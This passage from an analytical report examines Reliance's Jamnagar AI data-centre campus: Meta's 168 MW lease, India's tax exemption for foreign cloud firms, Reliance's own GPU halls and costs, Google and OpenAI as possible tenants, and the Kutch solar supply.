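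Without the exemption, India might claim tax on part of the worldwide profits of a foreign company that ran its global services from Indian servers. A country can usually tax a foreign company's business profits only if the company has a "permanent establishment" there, such as an office or factory, and servers can count as one. *Rewiring digital nexus* (Vasudevan, Bharadwaj and Manaktala, 2026) cites a 2018 Indian ruling on MasterCard, whose processing equipment stood on customers' premises in India. An Indian subsidiary owned the equipment, but the ruling authority held that MasterCard's functional control over it mattered more than ownership.

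Under the new rule, a foreign company can buy services from an Indian data centre without paying Indian income tax on the resulting income. The exemption runs from tax year 2026–27 through 2046–47, ending on 31 March 2047. If Reliance delivers Meta's building in June 2028, nearly 19 years of the exemption will remain.

The Indian companies in the chain still pay tax. Taxmann's *[Analysis] Finance Bill 2026* (2026), from an Indian tax publisher, gives an example in which an Indian data centre charges a Singapore cloud company ₹7 lakh a month. The cloud company adds its software and support and charges an Indian reseller ₹13.5 lakh a month, and the reseller charges the final customer ₹18 lakh a month. India taxes the profits of the data centre and the reseller but exempts the cloud company's income from the reseller if the cloud company meets the conditions.

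Reliance would be in the position of the data centre in this example, so its profit from the lease would remain taxable. It would gain from the exemption only if more foreign companies want Indian capacity, or will pay more for it. The exemption could hurt Reliance's own AI business, which must compete with foreign cloud companies that receive it.

Two other Indian data-centre operators, Yotta and ESDS, raised the same concern. Outlook Business' *Domestic Data Centres to Get Same Tax Benefits as Foreign Firms* reported that the technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, then said domestic operators would receive equal treatment.

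### Whether Meta qualifies

The original law had four conditions for the foreign company, as set out in TaxGuru's *FAQs — The Taxation and Other Laws (Amendment) Bill, 2026*, a copy of the government's questions and answers:

- The central government must have approved the company by name, in an official notification.
- The company must not own or operate any of the data centre's physical infrastructure or resources.
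- It must make all sales to users in India through an Indian reseller.
- It must keep and supply the information that the rules require.

The data centre also needed a notification, and an Indian company had to own and operate it. The government changed some of these rules in August 2026. Lok Sabha's *The Taxation and Other Laws (Amendment) Bill, 2026* (2026) shows that the lower house passed the bill on 6 August, with a general starting date of 1 April 2026. Both houses had approved it by 11 August, according to LiveLaw's *Parliament Passes Taxation Laws Amendment Bill, Paving Way For Possible UPI Charges* (2026), and Corpseed, a consultancy, reports that it is now law.

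The amendment removed both notifications and allowed an Indian operator to lease its data centre instead of owning it. It kept the rule against foreign companies owning or operating the data centre's resources. That rule is awkward for Meta if Srikanth was describing its lease, because a company that pays for its own GPUs normally owns them.

Taxmann argued in February that a foreign company would lose the exemption if it brought its own servers to a rented hall. The law's definition of a data-centre service includes servers and computers among the infrastructure that the provider uses. On that reading, the GPUs are part of the data centre, and Meta could not both own them and claim the exemption. Vasudevan and colleagues say only that tenant-owned equipment may cause complications and that the law does not define what it means to "own" or "operate" a data centre.

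Meta could perhaps solve the problem with an Indian subsidiary that would lease the building from Reliance, own the GPUs and sell computing to Meta's foreign companies. The August amendment makes this easier, since an Indian operator no longer has to own the building. IANS (2026) reported that Nasscom, the Indian technology industry's trade body, welcomed the change partly because it would help foreign companies with operations in India.

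India would still tax the subsidiary. If an Indian data-centre company belongs to the same group as its foreign customer and bases its charges on its costs, the tax authorities will accept a profit of 15% of those costs without detailed checking. A subsidiary with annual costs of $1 billion would declare a profit of $150 million and, at a tax rate of 25%, owe $37.5 million. Meta may find that acceptable in return for certainty about the rest of its profits.

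Srikanth's phrase "to the hyperscalers account" would fit either this arrangement or direct ownership, because it indicates who bears the cost but not which legal entity holds title. The June press release names Meta Platforms, Inc., the American parent, as Reliance's partner but does not identify the company that will sign as tenant.

Meta's control over the servers could create a tax problem even if their ownership does not. Dani, Chowdhury and Kapoor (2026) warn in *Taxation and Other Laws (Amendment) Bill, 2026* that a foreign company with significant control over servers in India could still have a taxable presence there and might lose the exemption. Meta would want its own engineers to decide what runs on its GPUs. Its tax lawyers, and possibly the courts, would have to work out how much of this it could do from abroad.

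The exemption may also not cover all of Meta's income, because the government designed it mainly for companies that sell cloud services, and Meta makes most of its money from advertising. Vasudevan and colleagues think the exemption applies most clearly when the foreign company resells computing or storage. If the company uses the data centre only to support another product, such as a video subscription, they think one could argue that the exemption should not cover all of that product's income. Meta's advertising business looks closer to the video subscription than to reselling computing or storage.

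The tax holiday may not explain Meta's decision. Meta signed before the August amendment, when it would have needed a government notification to qualify, and neither company has said it expects to claim the exemption. Demand from Indian users and a shortage of power elsewhere could justify the lease without the tax holiday.

### Gujarat's incentives

On 7 August 2026 Gujarat's government formally adopted its own data-centre policy for 2026–29, which targets 7.5 GW of what it calls green AI capacity, according to IANS's *Gujarat notifies data centre policy to build 7.5 GW green AI capacity* (2026). The target is nearly five times the capacity of all India's data centres that month. Meta's building would supply about 2% of the target.

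Gujarat's data-centre policy includes capital subsidies, help with power tariffs and incentives lasting 20 years, and it requires the use of green power, according to India Briefing's *Gujarat Launches Data Center Policy 2026-2029 to Attract Hyperscale Investments* (2026). A capital subsidy would go to whoever builds the data centre, so it could be worth more to Reliance than the national exemption. Lower power tariffs would help Meta, which pays for the energy.

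Gujarat adopted the policy two months after the lease, although Reliance may have known it was coming. Neither company has said whether the project will receive money under it. If it does, Reliance could spend less than the estimate above.

### The value of the deal to Reliance

The immediate financial gain looks small. Reliance earned ₹62,409 crore before interest, tax, depreciation and amortisation in July to September 2026, or about $72 million a day. Under the fifteen-year example, a year's rent from Meta would equal about three days of those earnings. The oil business had an exceptionally good quarter, but the comparison would not change much in an ordinary one.

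The case for the deal depends more on what it could lead to. TechRepublic argues that it makes Jamnagar part of the infrastructure behind global platforms, when the site might otherwise have served only Reliance's domestic business. Having Meta as a tenant also gives lenders and other customers some reassurance. Microsoft or Amazon would find it easier to consider a refinery district in Gujarat once another hyperscaler had committed to it, and easier still once the data centre was running successfully.

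TNW's *Meta signs its first India data-centre deal, leasing a 168MW AI facility* gives reasons to expect further demand. India has cheaper land, available power and more than a billion potential users, while AI is straining electricity grids in the United States and Europe. If these conditions last, Reliance will own a large site in a country where hyperscalers want to expand.

According to the same article, renewable power and desalinated water may not keep up as the site grows, given the strain on India's grid and water systems. Meta has agreed to pay for both, but Reliance has promised to supply them, so a shortage could delay construction or force Reliance to find other sources.

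The lease also limits what Reliance can earn. Reliance will receive rent and sell electricity, connections and services, but Meta will keep any profit from the AI itself. In exchange, Reliance avoids buying several billion dollars' worth of chips that may be out of date in a few years. This is a reasonable trade for a company entering a new industry, though it is more cautious than Ambani's speeches would suggest.

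TechRepublic describes the agreement as a strategic step and says its full importance will remain unclear until the companies disclose its value and workloads. The expansion option may matter more than either of these. At 168 MW, Meta is a useful first customer for a company of Reliance's size. If Meta eventually took 500 MW, the same assumptions would put Reliance's investment at $3.5 billion to $5 billion, and the campus would depend heavily on one tenant.

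## Reliance's own GPU halls

Reliance buys the GPUs for the halls it is building for itself at Jamnagar, has to find workloads for them, and loses money while they are idle. Meta carries these risks in the leased building.

Mukesh Ambani announced Reliance Intelligence, the subsidiary building these halls, in August 2025, with purposes that went well beyond data centres. Inc42's *Reliance’s Jio-Sized AI Leap* said these included making AI tools for the practical needs of ordinary Indians and recruiting leading researchers, but that it was unclear which parts were immediate and which were long-term. Ten months later, Ambani told shareholders that the aim was a profitable business selling AI infrastructure, platforms and services to consumers, companies and governments.

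### Who owns the halls

Reliance Industries owns all of Reliance Intelligence, which is not part of Jio Platforms, the telecom company that listed in October 2026. According to Reliance Industries' *RIL Q1 FY2026* (2026), Jio's head of strategy, Anshuman Thakur, said on a results call on 17 July that Meta's building was a project of the group's "intelligence business" rather than of Jio, and that the group was paying for it from its own balance sheet. He thought it was a little early to say whether Reliance would bring in partners.

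Investors who bought Jio shares in October therefore did not acquire a stake in the GPU halls. In its draft prospectus of June 2026, Jio Platforms reported that Reliance owned 66.43% of its shares, a Meta affiliate 9.98% and Google 7.73%. Jio planned to issue up to 270 million new shares, which would reduce those stakes to about 64.5%, 9.7% and 7.5%. It planned to use the proceeds to repay its telecom subsidiary's debts and for general corporate purposes. The abridged prospectus does not mention Reliance Intelligence.

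Reliance Intelligence will still depend on Jio Platforms for customers, and Jio will depend on it for computing. TelecomTV's *India's Reliance forms new AI subsidiary* reported that Jio was to play a key role in enabling the new company. The price Reliance Intelligence charges Jio for computing matters to investors because Reliance's shareholders own all of the profit that an AI service earns for Reliance Intelligence, but only about 64% of what it earns for Jio. Reliance therefore has a reason to set a high price, which Jio's other shareholders, including Meta and Google, have reason to watch.

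The prospectus lists dealings with the rest of the group among Jio's ten main internal risks, but the stated concern is disruption of services, not their price. Jio also warns that it cannot control how other Reliance companies use the "Jio" name, which most of Reliance's planned AI services carry.

### From 120 MW to 44 MW

In June, Akash Ambani told shareholders that the first 120 MW was due at the end of 2026. Executives did not revise that date on the July call. Karan Suri, who presented the update on the new-energy business, said the data centre was "scaling up at speed". Analysts asked about Meta's building but not about Reliance's own halls.

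Reliance's account changed on 30 October, when Srikanth, the finance chief, gave an answer on capital spending that also mentioned a hyperscaler's building. According to Reliance Industries, he said that 44 MW was in progress and that Reliance would finish it in "the next four to six months", or between the end of February and the end of April 2027. He added that Reliance was "thinking about another 120-megawatt", but that this would "take some time".

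Srikanth did not name the site, so his answer can be read in several ways. The 44 MW could be the first part of June's 120 MW, though he would then probably have mentioned the other 76 MW. Reliance could have added a smaller stage before the 120 MW and delayed the larger one. Or the 44 MW could be elsewhere in India, with the 120 MW at Jamnagar still to come. In all three cases, Reliance will not have 120 MW of its own running at Jamnagar by the end of December. It can meet that deadline only if it had already finished the first 120 MW by October and Srikanth meant a second stage. That is unlikely, because Reliance had announced the project so often that it would have been expected to announce its completion.

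The October schedule also misses Akash Ambani's January 2025 promise of AI infrastructure at Jamnagar within 24 months. Even a single 44 MW hall would be two to four months late.

A delay of that length is ordinary in construction. The reduction in size is more serious, because 44 MW is only 37% of what shareholders were expecting. "Thinking about" is also much weaker than Akash Ambani's statement in June that Reliance would commission the capacity by a stated date.

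Reliance does not appear to have explained the change. Late power from the Kutch solar project may be one cause. In July, Suri said Kutch would supply power before the end of 2026, but on the same October call, Suri expected its transmission link in the first quarter of 2027. The Jamnagar complex can already import power from the national grid, however, so a delay at Kutch would not necessarily delay the halls. Late equipment or a shortage of customers would explain the schedule equally well, but there is no public evidence for either.

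### Counting the GPUs

Akash Ambani said Reliance Industries was bringing into service an initial fleet of GB300s, a recent generation of Nvidia GPU, equivalent to more than 75,000 H100s "on an AI-inference basis". The industry uses the H100, an Nvidia chip from 2022, as a unit for comparing computing capacity. He said the fleet could grow to the equivalent of more than 200,000 H100s once the first 120 MW was fully working.

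He did not say how much power the initial fleet would need, but the two figures allow a guess:

200,000 ÷ 120 MW ≈ 1,670 H100-equivalents per MW

75,000 ÷ 1,670 ≈ 45 MW

This is so close to Srikanth's 44 MW that the initial fleet and the 44 MW stage are probably the same. That inference is fragile, because Ambani rounded both figures and introduced the fleet with the words "in addition", which could mean it is outside the 120 MW. If the inference is right, a fleet that Reliance was already "operationalising" in June will take at least eight months to reach full service.

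The number of physical GPUs is much smaller than 75,000. Nvidia sells the GB300 mainly as a rack holding 72 GPUs, and a full rack draws about 140 kilowatts. The table shows how many would fit if each power figure is all IT load, and how many if it also covers cooling and losses at a PUE of 1.3.

| | 44 MW | 120 MW |
|---|---|---|
| GPUs, if the figure is IT load | 22,600 (314 racks) | 61,700 (857 racks) |
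| GPUs, if the figure is total site power | 17,400 (241 racks) | 47,400 (659 racks) |
| H100-equivalents, by Reliance's count | More than 75,000 | More than 200,000 |
| H100s that each GPU would have to replace | 3.3 to 4.3 | 3.2 to 4.2 |

The true numbers of GPUs would be somewhat lower, because storage and the main network switches also use power.

Whether one GB300 can do the work of three or four H100s depends on the precision of the arithmetic. In the 8-bit and 16-bit arithmetic that developers have mostly used to train models, the GB300 is about 2.5 times as fast. In 4-bit arithmetic, it is more than seven times as fast as an H100 at its best, because the H100 has no hardware for 4-bit numbers and has to use 8-bit ones.

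Inference can make good use of 4-bit numbers. A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and for each token the chips must read the model's weights, the billions of numbers it learned in training, from memory. Storing each weight in 4 bits instead of 8 halves the amount to read, usually with little loss of quality. The GB300 also has about three and a half times as much memory as the H100, so it can handle more conversations at once and use each reading of the weights for all of them. Training gains less from the new hardware because it has traditionally needed more precise numbers. Small models that fit comfortably on an H100 also gain less.

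Reliance's ratio therefore favours the GB300 but is not outlandish. At 2.5 H100s per GPU, the initial fleet would be equivalent to 43,000–57,000 H100s, and the full 120 MW to 119,000–154,000. Since Reliance mostly wants to run models for a very large number of people, an inference measure is a reasonable choice, and Ambani said which measure he was using. Comparing the 200,000 figure with another company's count of actual H100s would be misleading, however.

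He also said this capacity placed Reliance among the largest AI infrastructure platforms under construction anywhere. That claim is harder to defend, since even 120 MW is below the average for the sites Epoch AI tracks.

### The services and their users

In June, Akash Ambani named five services that would run on the Jamnagar computers, all designed to work in 22 Indian languages. JioBharatIQ is a general assistant, AI Vyapar is for small merchants, JioHealthIQ is for medical support, JioLearnIQ is for students, and JioKrishiIQ is for farmers deciding what to plant and when to sell. Reliance also wants to host AI systems for companies, perhaps partly through Reliance Enterprise Intelligence Ltd, its joint venture with Meta named in Outlook Business' *Reliance Jio IPO on the Horizon*. Governments are the other intended customers, but Ambani named none that had signed up.

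The most unusual plan is an assistant that works inside ordinary phone calls. A Jio customer would say "Hey Jio" during a call, and the assistant would join to transcribe the conversation, summarise it afterwards or book a taxi. It would need no app, which matters because many people in India own very basic phones. Reliance promised to launch it before the end of 2026.

The initial fleet of 22,600 GPUs could probably run such a service even at busy times and have most of its capacity left over. Jio carries 20 billion minutes of voice a day, or about 14 million calls at any moment on average. If the assistant were active in 1% of them, it would have to follow roughly 140,000 conversations at once, or about six per GPU. Transcribing speech takes little computing power, and one modern GPU can handle hundreds of calls at once.

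Reliance may find it harder to attract enough paying users than to serve them. Jio already gives hundreds of millions of its customers free access to Google AI Pro, a subscription built on Google's Gemini models, so Reliance's assistant will compete with a strong free product that Reliance distributes. Akash Ambani's answer is that global companies build in English and translate later, while Jio is building AI natively in Indian languages, so that a Marathi farmer gets a system that "thinks and replies" in Marathi.

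The argument for this is economic as well as cultural. Many models break Hindi or Tamil text into more tokens than the same passage in English, which makes each answer slower and more expensive to produce. A model designed around Indian scripts could reduce that cost. But in his June speech Ambani did not name a model that Reliance had trained or publish any test results, so nobody outside the company can tell whether its services handle Marathi better than Gemini.

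### The price of cheap AI

Akash Ambani told shareholders that the first priority of Reliance Intelligence was to overcome the "scarcity and high cost of compute" in India. How far the company can lower that cost depends partly on how much of it comes from land, construction and electricity, where Reliance has advantages.

The estimate below uses the middle of the ranges given earlier for Meta's building. Chips, servers and network equipment cost $30 million per MW and last five years, and the building and its plant cost $8.5 million per MW and last fifteen. The estimate prices electricity at ₹5 per kilowatt-hour and treats the 44 MW as IT load. It leaves out interest, staff and profit.

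| Cost of one hour's work by one GPU | GPU always busy | GPU busy half the time |
|---|---|---|
| Chips, servers and network | $1.33 | $2.66 |
| Building, electrical plant and cooling | $0.13 | $0.25 |
| Electricity | $0.13 | $0.13 |
| Total | $1.59 | $3.04 |

Reliance can reduce the cost of computing most by keeping its GPUs busy. Leaving them idle half the time nearly doubles that cost, while free electricity would cut it by only about 8%. Jio's 542 million subscribers therefore help more than the solar farm does. Jio can run its own customer service, network management and call assistant in the halls from the first day, and schedule less urgent work at night.

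A rough benchmark for Reliance is the government's IndiaAI Mission, which rents out GPUs of various kinds at an average of about ₹65 an hour after subsidy. If one GB300 equals 3.3 H100s, Reliance's cost per H100-equivalent hour would be about ₹46 if the GPUs were always busy and ₹87 if they were busy half the time. Reliance could match the subsidised price without a subsidy, but only if its GPUs were busy well over half the time.

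The hardware may also become more expensive. Dinesh Taluja, the finance chief of Reliance's retail arm, told investors in October that the electronics industry was short of memory chips and that a weaker rupee had raised the cost of imports. He was explaining phone and television sales, but GPUs also contain a lot of memory, and Nvidia prices them in dollars.

Reliance could still afford to give Jio subscribers a good deal of free AI use. On the same assumptions, the chips for 120 MW would cost $3.6 billion, or $720 million a year. That is about ₹10 a month per subscriber, less than 5% of the ₹219 that the average customer pays. If each GPU produced 1,000 tokens a second, every subscriber could have nearly 10,000 tokens a day, perhaps 7,000 words of English. GPUs running larger models would produce fewer tokens, but most people would use far less than their share.

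Reliance could therefore bundle a basic assistant into a phone plan and recover the money through slightly higher tariffs or more loyal customers. It would find it much harder to get its costs below its rivals', because 84% of the cost in the first column is for equipment that they can also buy.

### How sovereign the halls would be

Reliance calls the Jamnagar project India's "sovereign AI backbone". Governments and companies generally use "sovereign" for AI that a country can run under its own law without another country's permission, though the word has no agreed technical meaning.

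Reliance's claim is good on ownership and location. An Indian company will own the halls, the computers will be in Gujarat, and Reliance plans to run them on Indian solar power. Ownership matters to a hospital or ministry because a 2018 American law lets US courts order American cloud companies to hand over data they control, even when it is stored abroad. An Indian owner is much less exposed to such an order than Google or Microsoft would be if they held the same records in Jamnagar.

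Indian ownership would also protect customers from a foreign supplier cutting them off. In July 2025, Microsoft suspended services to Nayara Energy, an Indian refiner part-owned by Russia's Rosneft, after the European Union imposed sanctions on it. Nayara's refinery is at Vadinar, a short distance along the coast from Jamnagar. Microsoft restored the services within days, after Nayara had gone to court in Delhi, but Indian businesses that saw the suspension understood why digital sovereignty mattered.

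The chips are the weakest point in the claim. Nvidia's most advanced GPUs come mostly from factories in Taiwan, and the US government decides who may buy them. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that would have limited most countries, including India, to computing power equal to about 50,000 H100s through 2027, apart from purchases by companies with special approval. Reliance's initial fleet would probably have used up India's entire allowance.

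The Trump administration withdrew that rule in May 2025, before companies had to comply. The remaining licensing requirements for advanced chips covered China and some other countries, but not India. The American and Indian governments said in a joint statement in February 2026 that they would increase their trade in GPUs. Reliance has therefore been buying in a favourable period, and it has not blamed export controls for its delay. But American policy went from capping GPU exports to India to encouraging them in about a year, and it could change back as quickly.

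The GPUs that Reliance already had would keep working under a new restriction, although Reliance would depend on Nvidia for software updates and spare parts. The restriction would cause trouble when Reliance next needed to buy GPUs. If GPUs have a useful life of about five years, Reliance has to return to the same foreign supplier at least that often, and sooner if it wants to grow.

Reliance's choice of models raises a similar problem, though less so with Meta than with Google, its other main partner. Meta publishes the weights of its Llama models, so Reliance can keep a copy in Jamnagar, adapt it and go on using it even if the partnership ends. However, the licence requires any group whose products have more than 700 million monthly users to make a separate agreement with Meta, and the Reliance group is not far from that threshold. Google does not publish Gemini's weights, so an Indian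 company that builds its business on Gemini depends on Google's terms wherever the model runs.

This also limits the "full model transparency" that Akash Ambani promised business customers. They can inspect Llama's weights but not all of its training data, and they can't inspect Gemini's weights or training data at all.

Akash Ambani told Reliance shareholders that "no company, however large, can build the future alone," and described combining the best global technology with Indian infrastructure, expertise and governance. That position is defensible, because no Indian company makes a chip that could replace the GB300, and waiting for one would leave Indian users renting computers from American companies. Mukesh Ambani's larger goal of national self-sufficiency in AI is much further off. The Jamnagar halls would give India control over where its data is and who runs the machines, but an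 American company would still design the chips, and the US government could stop Reliance from buying more.

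## Google Cloud and other tenants

On 29 August 2025, nine months before Meta announced its plans for Jamnagar, Google and Reliance said they would set up an AI-focused "cloud region" there. The companies have published much less about this project than about Meta's. According to DeshGujarat's *Reliance and Google to set up AI-focused cloud region in Jamnagar* (2025), Reliance will design, build and power the site. Google Cloud, the part of Google that rents out computing, will install its machines and software. Jio will link Jamnagar by fibre to large cities such as Mumbai and Delhi.

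Google calls the machines the AI Hypercomputer. They combine storage, networking and software with AI chips, which can be Nvidia's GPUs or Google's own TPUs. Google will also supply AI models, developer tools and finished applications.

The announcement does not mention a lease or rent. Reliance will build and power a site for Google's equipment, which resembles a landlord's role, but the companies may have arranged ownership and payments differently.

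### What a dedicated region is

A cloud region is a location where a provider has enough data-centre capacity to offer its services independently of its other sites. The provider usually divides it into zones, each with its own power and cooling, so that a fire or power cut in one leaves the others working. Customers choose which region holds their data and runs their programs. Google already has regions in Mumbai and Delhi, which may be why the announcement names those cities.

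Jamnagar is too far from Mumbai to be an extra zone of the Mumbai cloud region. Cloud providers try to keep the network round trip between zones to a millisecond or two, so that a database can save each change in two places before confirming it. The round trip between Jamnagar and Mumbai would take about nine milliseconds. Reliance could still run its main systems at Jamnagar and keep slightly delayed copies in Mumbai or Delhi.

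Most cloud regions are open to anyone with an account. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told Reliance's shareholders that the Jamnagar region would be "built for and dedicated to" Reliance, according to Reliance Industries' *Reliance at the Forefront of Building a Deep-tech Economy for Viksit Bharat* (2025). Reliance will therefore be Google's customer as well as its host. Meta is only a tenant and will use its building for its own products.

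DeshGujarat reports that Reliance will use the region to provide AI services to large and small companies, software developers and public-sector organisations. These customers would presumably buy from Reliance, but it is unclear from the announcement whether they could also buy directly from Google.

Reliance already has work it could move to Jamnagar. Pichai said Google Cloud was the group's largest public-cloud partner and ran some of its most important systems. The announcement particularly emphasises retail. Reliance's shops and websites handled 434 million transactions in July to September 2025, according to Reliance Industries' *Financial Results Presentation Q2 FY26* (2025). That is only about 55 a second on average, so recording sales would use little of a large data centre's capacity. Using AI to forecast demand, recommend products and answer customers would take far more computing.

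### Who pays whom

The assumptions used earlier for Reliance's own halls give a rough idea of what the region would cost. For each megawatt of IT load, the chips, servers and network equipment would cost about $6 million a year, and the building and electricity about $0.6 million each. If Google bought the equipment and paid Reliance $1.2 million a year per megawatt for the site and power, it would have to recover $7.2 million a year per megawatt from its customers.

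If Reliance were the only customer, its cloud bill would include the rent Google paid it, so Reliance would bear the whole cost. It would profit only by reselling services for more than it paid Google. The arrangement could still suit Reliance, because Google would bear the risk of idle machines. However, large cloud customers often commit to minimum spending, and such a commitment would shift much of that risk back to Reliance.

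Reliance is building its own GPU halls for many of the same customers. Its best reason to host a Google region too is probably Google's Gemini models, which, unlike Meta's Llama, Reliance cannot copy into its own halls. With a Google region at Jamnagar, a hospital could use Gemini while keeping its records in Gujarat.

The Google Cloud region would be less sovereign than Reliance's own data halls, because American courts could order Google to hand over any data it controlled there. Public-sector customers are likely to care about this more than retailers.

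### Capacity, opening date and progress

The August 2025 announcement gives no capacity, cost or opening date for the region. Reliance Industries listed the region in its results presentation that October, again without these details.

Srikanth did not mention the region either in an answer about capital spending on 30 October 2026, according to Reliance Industries' transcript. The unnamed hyperscaler in that answer could be Google but is more likely to be Meta, because Reliance has a deadline for Meta's building. In July, Jio's head of strategy, Anshuman Thakur, said Reliance and Meta had a clear plan to deliver all 168 MW at once, according to Reliance Industries.

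If Srikanth meant Meta, Google's region could be part of the 44 MW or 120 MW he also mentioned. It could also be planned for a later round of spending, or have stalled. Without a published contract or any report of construction, it is safest to treat the region as an announced project of unknown size.

The term "cloud region" gives little indication of size. Microsoft Azure gained a region at Jamnagar in 2021, in a data centre that Jio set up under the companies' ten-year alliance. That site and another in Nagpur, in central India, started with a combined capacity of about 10 MW. Google's region could be equally small and still match the description in the announcement.

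### Press reports of a gigawatt with Google

Some press accounts gave a size for the cloud region that neither Reliance nor Google had stated. Outlook Money's *Reliance Industries Share Price Jumps Over 3% After Q2 Results* (October 2025) reported that Reliance was setting up a gigawatt-scale data centre at Jamnagar "in partnership with Google Cloud".

The article covered Reliance's results call of 17 October 2025, where Thakur mentioned the "gigawatt scale DC in Jamnagar" and, in the next sentence, a cloud region "working with Google" (Reliance Industries, *RIL Q2 2025*, 2025). The slides for the call listed the two as separate items. Mukesh Ambani had also presented them separately in August, when he assigned the gigawatt-scale centres to Reliance Intelligence before introducing the Google partnership.

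Outlook Money seems to have merged two neighbouring sentences. The article may still be partly right, because Reliance has not said that Google's cloud region will be outside its gigawatt campus. Google's machines could fill one of the campus buildings and count towards the total. But the companies' statements do not support describing the whole gigawatt as a joint project with Google.

### Google's larger project at Visakhapatnam

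On 14 October 2025, less than seven weeks after the Jamnagar announcement, Google announced a much larger project at Visakhapatnam, a port on India's east coast. Google Cloud's *Google Announces First AI Hub in India* (2025) puts the investment at about $15 billion over five years and calls it Google's largest in India to date. Google's Indian partner is the Adani Group, a conglomerate that competes with Reliance in renewable energy, according to Outlook Business' *After Google, Reliance Plans to Set Up 1-GW AI Data Centre*.

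| | Jamnagar | Visakhapatnam |
|---|---|---|
| Announced | 29 August 2025 | 14 October 2025 |
| Size | Not given | Gigawatt-scale |
| Investment | Not given | About $15 billion, 2026–2030 |
| Indian partner | Reliance | Adani Group |
| Main purpose | Cloud region dedicated to Reliance | Google's AI and consumer services |

*Google to invest $15 billion in India AI data center* (Fatimah, 2025) quoted Thomas Kurian, the head of Google Cloud, as saying that the Indian data centre was the largest AI hub Google was investing in outside the United States. He described it as part of a network of AI centres in 12 countries.

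These statements put a loose upper limit on Google's plans at Jamnagar. If Visakhapatnam is Google's largest investment in India, Google had committed less than $15 billion to Jamnagar by October 2025. At the $20 million to $40 million per megawatt assumed earlier for chips, servers and networks, $15 billion would equip 375 to 750 MW. A gigawatt of Google's machines at Jamnagar therefore looks unlikely, unless Reliance pays for much of the equipment or Google has expanded its plans since.

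By the same arithmetic, $15 billion would not be enough to equip a gigawatt data centre at Visakhapatnam either. "Gigawatt-scale" probably describes the size the site could eventually reach, as it does in Reliance's announcements. Adani may also pay for some of the buildings and power supply, which would let Google spend more of its own money on machines.

Google's choice of Visakhapatnam for its largest Indian project makes Google less likely to become the main tenant at Jamnagar. Google had owned part of Jio Platforms since 2020, when it paid $4.5 billion for the stake, and had just agreed to work with Reliance on a cloud region. It still put the project on the opposite coast with one of Reliance's competitors, so owning part of Jio evidently does not commit Google to renting from Reliance.

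Google's choice of Visakhapatnam does not show that it thought Jamnagar unsuitable or had abandoned its region there. It announced the $15 billion project less than seven weeks after the Jamnagar announcement, which is too little time to plan one of that size, so it must already have been working on Visakhapatnam. The sites also serve different purposes. Google plans to land new subsea cables at Visakhapatnam, which suits a hub for its global network, while a region dedicated to Reliance belongs near Reliance's own operations. Reliance itself announced plans for a data centre at Visakhapatnam a month after Google did, without abandoning Jamnagar.

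### Free Gemini for Jio customers

Google and Reliance also work together on consumer AI. *Partnering with Reliance to bring the best of Google AI* (Woodward and Ben-Yair, 2025) announced on 30 October 2025 that Jio customers with unlimited 5G plans would get Google's AI Pro subscription free for 18 months. The offer started with customers aged 18 to 25 and was to expand to every eligible customer.

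The subscription then normally cost ₹1,950 a month in India, about nine times what the average Jio customer pays for phone service. The first free subscriptions will run out in the spring of 2027, and few people are likely to keep theirs at that price. In July 2026 Thakur mentioned the Gemini partnership among the services that help Jio attract and keep customers, according to Reliance Industries.

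Google launched the offer using data centres elsewhere, so the offer is not evidence that Google needs capacity at Jamnagar. Pichai described the Jamnagar region as dedicated to Reliance, which suggests that it is meant for the group's own systems and services. Reliance could still build products on Gemini and run them there.

### OpenAI and other possible tenants

OpenAI is the best-documented possible tenant apart from Google, but the reports describe only talks. On 22 March 2025 the technology news site The Information reported that OpenAI and Meta were each discussing AI partnerships with Reliance. Reuters' *OpenAI, Meta in talks with Reliance for AI partnerships, The Information reports* says one possibility was for Jio to distribute ChatGPT. That would not require OpenAI to rent anything at Jamnagar.

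In September 2025, Outlook Business' *Stargate Project May Land in India as OpenAI Holds Talks* described OpenAI's early discussions with four Indian data-centre operators, Yotta, CtrlS, Sify and E2E Networks, about bringing its $500 billion Stargate computing programme to India. OpenAI was talking separately to Reliance about Jamnagar. Infinity Compliance's *OpenAI is in talks with Reliance Industries to bring Stargate to India* (2025), a repost of the news, is dated 9 September.

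Vishwakarma's *OpenAI in talks with Ambani's Reliance, others*, citing the newspaper ET, reports that OpenAI had been in discussions with Reliance for more than six months. The talks must therefore have started by early March, so they may be the same ones that The Information described. OpenAI was asking the other operators about their installed capacity, power supply and locations, as a company would if it were still comparing sites.

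Meta's talks with Reliance led to a joint venture in August 2025 and a lease in June 2026, but OpenAI's talks do not appear to have produced a contract for Jamnagar. In February 2026 OpenAI instead agreed to take 100 MW of capacity in India from Tata Consultancy Services, which could expand to 1 GW. OpenAI could still rent from Reliance.

Microsoft's existing Azure region is separate from Reliance's new AI campus, and there is no clear sign that Microsoft or Amazon has signed a lease there. Nvidia's known role at Jamnagar is to supply chips to Reliance.

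The most recent evidence is Srikanth's October answer, in which he mentioned a building for only one hyperscaler. He would have had good reason to mention a second large tenant if Reliance had signed one and expected to start building for it within a year. He could have left out a small customer, a project due to start later or talks that had not yet led to a contract.

Reliance may find it easier to get more business from Meta than to sign a new tenant. Meta has an option to expand, and Thakur told analysts in July that its project would get "scaled up a lot more".

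## Electricity from the Kutch solar project

The computers in the Jamnagar halls will run day and night, and Reliance has promised to power them mainly from sunlight. In June 2026 Akash Ambani told shareholders that the company's own AI halls would run entirely on clean energy from its solar project across the gulf in Kutch, according to Reliance Industries' *Transcript- RIL AGM* (2026). The promise to Meta is less specific. The companies' joint statement, quoted in The Pioneer's *RIL, Meta partner to develop 168 MW AI enabled data centre* (2026), offers renewable power without naming Kutch, so Reliance could keep that promise by buying power from another company's wind farm.

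### From the panel factory to the computer hall

Reliance wants to own every step between raw silicon and the data centre's computers. At Jamnagar it plans to melt purified silicon (polysilicon) into ingots, slice the ingots into wafers, turn the wafers into solar cells and assemble the cells into panels (modules). A second factory nearby will make batteries. Crews will install the panels and batteries in Kutch, and a high-voltage line will carry the electricity to Jamnagar. During the day, the solar farm will power the data centre and charge the batteries, which will power it after sunset.

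The panels use heterojunction cells, in which very thin layers of amorphous silicon coat a crystalline wafer and reduce the losses at its surface. Anant Ambani told shareholders that the panels yield about 2% more energy than conventional ones, degrade 25% more slowly and perform 15% better in heat. Heat performance matters in Kutch because a conventional panel loses roughly 0.3% of its output for each degree above 25°C, or about 10.5% at 60°C. If the 15% improvement applies to that rate, Reliance's panels would lose about 9% at the same temperature.

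Making its own equipment saves Reliance a supplier's profit margin and protects it from import restrictions. But factory delays can hold up the solar farm, unless Reliance is willing to buy panels or batteries from a competitor.

### Land and planned output

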